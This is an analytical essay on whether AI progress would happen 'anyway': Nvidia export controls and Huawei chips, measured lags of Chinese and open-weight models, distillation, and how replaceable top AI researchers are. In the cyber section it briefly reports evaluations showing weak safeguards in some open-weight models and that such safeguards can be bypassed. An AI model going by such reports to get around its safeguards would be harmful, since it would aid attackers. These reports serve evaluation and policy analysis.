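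The unofficial price of Nvidia's chips in China has risen much more. By the end of October 2026, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne attributes the figure to one person familiar with the market, so the exact price is uncertain. If Ascend chips were a close substitute, many buyers would have switched to them long before the price tripled.

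Huawei's chips may be hard to get despite their smaller price rise, because a maker can keep prices below what buyers would pay and make them wait instead. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) says that SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

Chinese companies also still order from Nvidia when they can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and comply with the American rules. The cards' combined list price is over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne, or almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. Beijing made companies cancel orders for a similar card in 2025, however, so these orders may not be filled.

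### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

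Smuggling is evidence that Chinese chips have not fully replaced the restricted ones, because few buyers would pay such high prices if a Chinese chip did the job as well. It is also evidence that the controls leak. More smuggling would strengthen the case that China cannot make equivalent chips itself, but also the case that the controls achieve little. Which of these matters more depends on how many chips got through. McGuire considers that the most important question for the hearings, and says Huang could not or would not answer it.

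Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that allegedly diverted chips to China. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, weeks after the United States tightened its controls. According to McGuire, who cites the New York Times, Megaspeed had no customers and very little money at that point, but it won a commitment from Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

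If that account is right, "someone else will sell it" was true of a single sale to Megaspeed. But the other sellers were reselling Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could have pressed its customers to stop, and Washington could have required licences, as it did for Singapore in November 2026. Neither Nvidia nor Washington could have restricted Huawei's sales in these ways.

Chinese companies also rented American chips in data centres abroad, which the United States largely allowed until the November rule. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that these rentals provided about 30% of their AI computing power, according to Kok and colleagues. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the amount available to them would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. All the chips Huawei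 makes in 2026 amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Companies and bankers reacted immediately to the new rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "it sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A company that could easily get equivalent chips from Huawei would have little reason to cut its plans, although executives may be tempted to blame the rules for other problems.

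### What Beijing would have let in

Despite this demand, Beijing has kept most H200s out. The number of chips that legally reach China is the smallest of what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits and what companies want to buy. Washington had licensed about 879,000 chips by May 2026, but Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000 H200s. If those limits had held, refusing all the H200 licences would have kept fewer than 200,000 chips out of China.

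For a while, the two governments' conditions together blocked sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. At that point, Tom's Hardware reports, Nvidia had licences and orders but had shipped no H200s. A refusal by Nvidia to sell would have made no difference in those months, even though no rival had replaced it.

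Beijing's limits also reduce what American sales could achieve. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models) and to reserve the H200s for training. Under that policy, Huawei keeps a protected market for inference no matter how many licences Washington grants. American sales would add to China's training capacity without stopping Chinese developers from learning to use Ascend chips.

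Chip sellers can reply that the controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers. ABC News notes that by the time Huang had persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales, Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Tan Kong Yam, a Singaporean economist quoted by Kok and colleagues, thinks China has learned that it can't depend on the goodwill of American executives. The order of events fits this explanation, but a government that already wanted its own chip industry had reason to protect Huawei anyway.

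### The case that controls strengthen Huawei

Huang says American export policy has "already largely backfired". The strongest argument for this view is that, over several years, the controls could make Huawei a stronger competitor than Nvidia would otherwise have faced. When Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they order from Huawei, which uses the revenue to design better chips. Developers adapt their models to CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, and find faults that Huawei can fix. Each model they adapt makes the next one easier to adapt, so even if Washington later lifts the controls, some buyers will stay with Huawei. Huawei could then sell the same chips and software abroad.

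DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei's engineers could optimise for it, but did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same. Alibaba and Tencent were offering V4 within hours of its release, and the surge in demand led cloud companies to buy Huawei's Ascend chips sooner than they had planned. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, now has more than four million developers. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, has far more, but Chinese developers would have had much less reason to learn CANN if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

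The evidence is weaker for training, where DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government also withdrew its demand that companies train on domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, July 2026) reported that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. DeepSeek published V4 in standard formats, so it also runs on Nvidia's chips, and companies that use it are not tied to Huawei.

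The large orders for Nvidia's graphics cards suggest that four years of controls have not made Chinese buyers loyal to Huawei. Huang's supporters could fairly object that buyers who face a year's wait for Ascend chips will take whatever they can get. We will know how much CANN keeps developers on Huawei's chips only when both companies' chips are plentiful and developers have to choose between them.

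Extra orders don't produce extra chips if the factories are full, and this is the biggest problem for the argument. The United States also restricts the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. SMIC is at 98% of capacity, so much of the demand that Nvidia leaves behind leads to higher prices and longer waits. But SMIC aims to increase its production of advanced chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. If it succeeds, the extra orders could lead to many more chips.

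### Controls or industrial policy

China's effort to build a chip industry began well before 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national semiconductor investment fund, the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. The next year it published *Made in China 2025*, a plan to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology, including chips. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States restricted its purchases. So the controls can't be the reason China has a domestic AI chip maker, but they could have helped that company grow faster.

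The Big Fund raised about 204 billion yuan in its second round, in 2019, and 344 billion in its third, in 2024. If the third round had grown by the same proportion as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion. Three rounds are far too few to establish a trend, and the fund supports the whole chip industry rather than AI chips alone, so the extra 44 billion can't be confidently attributed to the controls.

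The period before 2022 is also an imperfect baseline. ABC News dates the Chinese chipmakers' rush towards self-sufficiency to the 2019 restrictions on Huawei. If those restrictions sped up investment, they caused some of the growth in supply between 2019 and 2022, and an analyst who treats all of that growth as the normal trend will underestimate the effect of American policy.

A better test would compare chips that the United States controls with chips that China's industrial policy also supports but the United States does not control, such as simple processors for cars. Suppose annual growth in China's production of car chips rose from 20% to 30% after 2022, while growth in its production of AI chips rose from 20% to 50%. Industrial policy might explain ten points of the increase for AI chips, and the controls might explain up to 20. Some of those 20 points would come from the worldwide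 boom in AI, so the analyst would also need to know how fast AI chip production grew in countries that faced no controls.

The dates of factory approvals would also help show whether the chip controls caused the expansion. The controls did not cause SMIC or Huawei to build a factory approved before October 2022, but they probably did lead to a later one if its board papers cite the loss of Nvidia's chips and the orders that followed. Outsiders rarely see such papers, but they can compare what companies announced before and after each American rule. Chinese officials' targets are less useful because officials have reason to present every advance as proof that sanctions don't work.

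Supporters of the controls have the better evidence for the next few years. Chinese buyers are paying more, waiting longer and cutting their plans, which they would not do if Huawei could replace what they had lost. The sellers' argument is about a later period, when Huawei may have factories and software paid for by customers Nvidia could not serve. That argument is plausible, but no one has yet measured how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. Huawei's success also depends on whether the United States and its allies keep chipmaking equipment out of China. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of 2026 that would ban exports to China of a whole class of circuit-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. If the ban works, Huawei will find it much harder to fill its extra orders.

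## How soon rivals match a leading AI model

A developer who defends a risky release usually predicts that a rival will have a similar model within months. This prediction is easier to test than most because researchers can run both companies' models on the same benchmarks and measure the lag, the time a rival takes to match a newly released model. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months for the best Chinese and other freely downloadable models, depending mainly on which benchmarks the researchers chose and what they counted as a match.

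### Measuring the lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged an average of four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. It compared them on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This standard is generous to open-weight models, because they had to come out ahead in only 5% of the simulations that Epoch AI ran to allow for uncertain scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

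A rough check gives a similar answer. The average gap between the two groups was 8 points, and Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Chinese models also trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The two comparisons cover much the same models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

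Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes its own index. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used it to calculate how long after the first closed model to reach the same score each open-weight model was released. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

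The longest estimates come from tests that developers can't see in advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked level with American models that were only two months old. (DeepSeek was more modest than its own figures: CFR notes that its technical paper put the lag at three to six months.)

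CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in being ahead, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, and a model tuned that way will do worse on new work. Private tests are therefore a better guide to whether a rival could replace a model.

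| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 against closed models, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, April 2026 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open against closed, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

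Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is much less useful because a difference in scores depends on how hard the test is. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put Anthropic's lead in March at 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June. Almost any gap will look small on a test that both models get almost entirely right. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a mathematics exam that GPT-5.5 answered perfectly, and 34 points behind on a private test of software engineering.

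### The next developer is weeks behind

American developers catch up with each other much sooner than Chinese developers catch up with them. By Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher two weeks later. The differences were about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the companies are better described as level.

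The replacement claim is therefore much stronger for one American company than for all of them together. If Google had kept Gemini 3.1 Pro to itself, users would have had a model about as good two weeks later. If every American developer had stopped, the best remaining models would have been several months behind. On these figures, if a worried company stopped on its own, as Kratsios advises, the country would lose very little, and for the same reason AI would not slow down much.

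Two weeks is also far too short to copy a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes about three months for a training run alone, so OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.4 Pro before Google released its model. OpenAI could still have been responding to Google's earlier models, or to what it expected Google to do next.

### What the measurements leave out

Researchers compare release dates, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. If the leader tests a model for four months before release and the rival releases its own as soon as it is finished, a four-month lag between the releases means an eight-month lag between the finished models. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models private.

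Releases also come in jumps, and a follower rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier leader. The analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that using the nearest leading model above or below the follower's score will overstate or understate the lag, and prefers to fit smooth trends to both leaders' and followers' scores.

More importantly, these methods measure how long ago the leaders first reached the follower's current level. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the new model's level. The two lags are equal only if the follower improves at the leader's pace. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag behind o3 was already longer than the seven-month average.

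### Why a few months can matter

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the longest horizon on its tasks, most of which involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. If a rival follows the same path L months later, its horizon is 2^(−L/3.6) times the leader's.

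| Lag | Rival's horizon as a share of the leader's | Rival's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 91% | 25 hours |
| 4 months | 46% | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 31% | 9 hours |
| 8 months | 21% | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 3 hours |

A rival six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, it could handle tasks 55% as long. The same lag in months therefore leaves a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, about a model released in July 2026 by Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but adds that "the months are denser now".

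The Chinese model Kimi K3 caused alarm in Washington. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Another article was headlined *China just erased America's AI lead*.

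Six days after that headline, government testers published results that looked quite different. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

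But K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, and even the most capable models managed it only six or seven times. An attacker with the weaker model can keep trying, and if each attempt has a one-in-ten chance, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no defenders, while real networks have defenders who might notice the failed attempts. Still, a model months behind the leader can be capable enough for some crimes.

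Until a rival is good enough, defenders have the kind of head start Patel described for Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, published in October, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, so the lag may have stopped shrinking.

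Whether six months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. A company that takes a year to update its computers benefits much less from a six-month lead than one that takes a week.

The rival's version may also be more dangerous. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also bypass its safeguards. This evidence supports developers who say that a less careful rival is coming, but it doesn't show whether their own releases make that rival arrive sooner.

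### When several people get there at once

Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. People who make the replacement argument can reasonably cite these cases as evidence that no single person is essential once the necessary ideas and tools exist.

A collection of duplicated discoveries can make duplication seem more common than it is, because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody duplicated. A hundred duplicated discoveries could come from a total of two hundred or ten thousand. The collection can also understate how replaceable discoverers were, because other researchers drop the same project once someone publishes, and nobody records that they would have finished it a year later. To estimate how often a discoverer was replaceable, we would have to start from a list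 of all important discoveries and find out who else was working on each.

It's also hard to tell whether two seemingly independent discoveries really were independent. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). At first sight, the two releases are very strong evidence that someone else would have proved it if Anthropic hadn't.

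The two proofs are good evidence that both companies could solve the problem, but the shared date is suspicious. If two teams finish independently at random times within the same two months, the chance that they finish on the same day is about one in 60. More likely, one company had a proof ready and released it when it heard about the other's. That would still support the replacement claim, since the second proof already existed. But one company might instead have heard that a proof was coming and then set its own AI to work on the problem, in which case the first proof helped to cause the second.

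AI has made the second explanation more plausible. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. When a search takes days, a group that hears even a rumour of a proof can find another one before the first is public.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If OpenAI is right, two groups were independently close to a solution and neither was essential. But if Buckmaster is right, we can learn little from OpenAI's result about what it would have done without the other group. Anyone using the results as evidence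 needs to know when each group started and what it had heard about the other's work, because the results alone don't show whether the groups worked independently.

### Whether the leader's release speeds up the rival

Measured lags may understate how long rivals would take on their own, because they count from the leader's release, which may have helped the rivals. Suppose a leader releases a model in January and a rival matches it in July. If the rival would have needed until the following January without the leader's example, holding the model back would have delayed public access to that capability by 12 months, rather than the six the leader would have expected from past lags.

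Releasing a model can help rivals match it. They learn that something is possible, so they no longer have to wonder whether to try. The developer may publish its methods, and staff who change jobs may take them along. Rivals can also train their own models on the released model's answers. Investors and governments are more willing to fund competitors once they see a product succeed.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the obvious example of a model provoking rivals to build their own. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe it as a shock that sent Chinese developers scrambling to do so. The Chinese government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, so official ambition alone hadn't produced a rival. However, the United States had restricted chip exports a month before ChatGPT's release, which gave China another reason to hurry. Even so, OpenAI released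 GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat it on Epoch AI's index until May 2024, the longest lag in the data.

Rivals followed much faster after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

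This looks like what *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too. But some of them may already have been close to the same result. The same essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic probably had most of the pieces and needed only to know which ones worked. In that case, OpenAI may have saved its rivals some months of searching, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

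AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a clearer case because the academics who followed it described what they knew. They had a rough outline of its design but not the details. Within seven months they built their own system, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. An outline and the knowledge that the design worked were enough for a small team to get close to AlphaFold 2, but not to match it.

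Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for the Chinese developers' shortage of computing power, which it estimates is roughly tenfold. Those developers still have to run their own experiments and then train a new model, while the leader keeps improving. American companies also get ideas from what DeepSeek publishes.

Training on a leader's answers, known as distillation, probably helps followers more. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it lets a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models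 to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

People disagree about how to judge distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it a campaign to extract American capabilities, whereas Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted industry technique. This disagreement doesn't affect the claim that someone else will do it anyway. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation. It competes with them, so it has an interest in saying so. But if it is right, it can't also treat their progress as something that would happen whatever it did, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use.

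American companies and the US government have begun to close some of these routes. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their blocks on distillation in 2026, and in November the government restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that the measures were delaying Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

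These are forecasts, some of them from companies with a reason to complain about the rules. If they prove right, the lag depended partly on what American companies sold and what American officials allowed. The two measures were introduced together, so it will be hard to tell how much of any delay is due to the missing answers and how much to the missing chips.

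## Whether key researchers can be replaced

Researchers with doubts about an AI company can apply the replacement argument to themselves: "If I turn this job down, someone else will take it." This predicts only that one vacancy will be filled. It is bolder to predict that the whole field will advance at the same pace without a particular person or team. Either prediction can be true when the other is false. The company might fill the vacancy by hiring from a rival, which leaves the rival short of a researcher and could slow the field. Or the job might stay unfilled while the person who turned it down does the same research elsewhere, so the field keeps its pace.

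### Filling a vacancy

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, made the prediction about vacancies one of its founding ideas. Its example was a surgeon who saves 100 lives, but whose true effect is smaller if someone else would have taken the post. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation stood by that reasoning but apologised for how it had sometimes used it. It had suggested that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero, and offered this as a partial defence of jobs that might do harm.

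Its revised view is that a worker's true effect is smaller than it looks, but usually nobody knows by how much. The employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse. A runner-up who takes the job also gives up other work, which leaves a gap elsewhere.

The size of the effect depends largely on how scarce the skill is. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference, notes that economists study this through the elasticity of labour. The formula for the replacement rate works here with wages in place of prices. One worker is a tiny part of the market, so s is almost 1 and the rate is e/(e + d). Suppose d is 0.5. If plenty of qualified people would come forward for slightly higher pay, e might be 4, and others would replace 89% of the work of someone who declines. If a substitute needs years of training, e might be 0.1, and the rate would be 17%.

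Junior jobs at charities are probably close to the first case. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes hundreds of people competing for jobs that may require only a year of vaguely defined experience. Leading the training of a large AI model is closer to the second case. A Chinese headhunter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026, in Chinese) says only about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Headhunters profit from scarcity, but a ByteDance recruiter said that the company's own list in 2024 had only a few hundred names. The supply grows slowly because people learn this work by training models on thousands of chips, and few companies can give them the chance.

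Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied the unexpected deaths of 34,000 German workers to test how easily employers can replace people. If employers could have hired equally good substitutes at once, the deaths should not have affected colleagues' pay. Instead, the remaining workers' wages rose on average and they became more likely to stay, which suggests that their employers needed them more. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because their own work was worth less without that person.

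Replacement was hardest where skills were specialised and few outsiders had them. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of an earlier version, Jäger explains that new employees need time to build specialised skills before they can replace experienced ones. Jäger thinks the same probably applies when a worker quits or another firm hires them away.

### When a field loses a scientist

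A field can recover from losing a researcher even when the researcher's employer can't. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared these subfields before and after each death with about 31,000 similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died, to separate the effect of the death from the ordinary rise and decline of a subject.

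After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and other researchers published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase from other researchers built up gradually and was large enough to offset the co-authors' decline by the fifth year.

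Azoulay and colleagues left the star's own papers out of the counts, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem that fields can do without their stars. They don't show that anyone made up for what the star would have written. The newcomers also did different work. They mostly came from other fields, drew on a different body of research and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. The claim that someone else will do it was therefore roughly true of the number of papers in these subfields, but not of their content.

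In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) found much less recovery in German science. The paper compares the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities with the later Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run, whereas losing 10% of its buildings cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to the 42nd after the first loss and to the 48th after the second. The loss of star scientists did the most harm.

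The two results are compatible because Waldinger measured the output of departments, whereas Azoulay and colleagues measured that of research fields. A dismissed physicist who emigrated could go on working abroad, so science lost less than Germany did. German universities also lost many scientists at once and had fewer left to hire as replacements. One resignation from an AI company is more like a single scientist's death, but a mass walkout could do lasting damage to a company, as the dismissals did to German universities.

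Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where costly equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Leading AI developers resemble those teams much more than they resemble a biomedical subfield. An outsider with a good idea and an ordinary grant can start a biology project but can't train a leading model. The need for equipment also makes Waldinger's comparison less useful for AI, because departments in the 1930s could do a lot of their research without expensive machines.

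### What high pay shows

In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that only a few leadership roles came with that much, and that the sum was total pay rather than a signing bonus, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026, in Chinese). Meta also offered the researcher Andrew Tulloch a package that could have reached $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and strong share performance. Tulloch refused it, joined Meta months later for undisclosed pay, and told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026, in Chinese), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that he delayed leaving until the company launched its Muse models.

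Such offers are good evidence that employers think these people are hard to replace, since no company would pay so much if it could hire someone equally good for an ordinary salary. They are weaker evidence that the difference in ability is large. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and the best researcher gets 1% more out of it than the second best. Hiring the best is worth $100 million a year to the company, although the field would advance almost as fast if the second best did the work instead.

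Rivalry can raise pay even further. 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese-language essay on the business site Huxiu, argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Suppose two companies share a $10 billion market equally, and a researcher would give either of them five more percentage points. Each company would have $5.5 billion if it hired the researcher and $4.5 billion if its rival did, so each could rationally bid up to $1 billion. The market would be the same size either way, so a bid like this reflects competition for market share and is almost no evidence of how fast AI would advance without the researcher.

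Pay also depends on how much cash the bidders have. 宁明亮 expects the premium to shrink if the big technology companies run short of cash or AI revenue falls short of expectations. Pay could therefore fall sharply even if researchers became no easier to replace.

### When researchers leave

According to figures that 宁明亮 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. It still released competitive models, which suggests that a large company can absorb heavy turnover, although Meta's models might have been better if more people had stayed.

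In the same figures, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers is only 0.8 years. Short tenure at a growing company is poor evidence that people are leaving, and Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If that growth took a year, at least 60% of the researchers arrived within the year. With steady hiring and no departures, the median tenure would then be about 0.83 years.

All 11 of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI have reportedly left the company. The last two left in March 2026, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). That month Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). In August SpaceX, which had bought xAI, completed a $60 billion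 purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was counting on them to help it catch up (Pearl, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, 2026).

Musk's decision to spend $60 billion on another company is some evidence that founders are hard to replace, though he also got its product and customers. But the departures may not have caused xAI's troubles. Musk's remark suggests that xAI had problems before the last founders left, and those problems may be why some of them went. The rest of the field also didn't slow down when xAI did. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported in May that xAI would share the computing power of more than 220,000 processors with Anthropic, whose researchers could then use equipment that xAI had assembled.

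Most researchers who leave one AI company join or found another. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz helped found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, then moved to OpenAI. In August 2026, Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left for Meta. Such moves can speed up the field by spreading methods. 智能涌现 credits Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance make the breakthrough behind its video model, Seedance. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews. Someone who resigns over safety and then joins a competitor may therefore slow one company while helping another. The field loses their work only if they stop doing it.

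### Alec Radford and the course of language models

Small teams made some of the most important early advances in language models. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's models, had eight authors. OpenAI's first GPT paper, in 2018, had four, with Alec Radford as lead author. The GPT-3 paper, in 2020, had 31. Author lists are a rough guide to who did the work, but not to who else could have done it.

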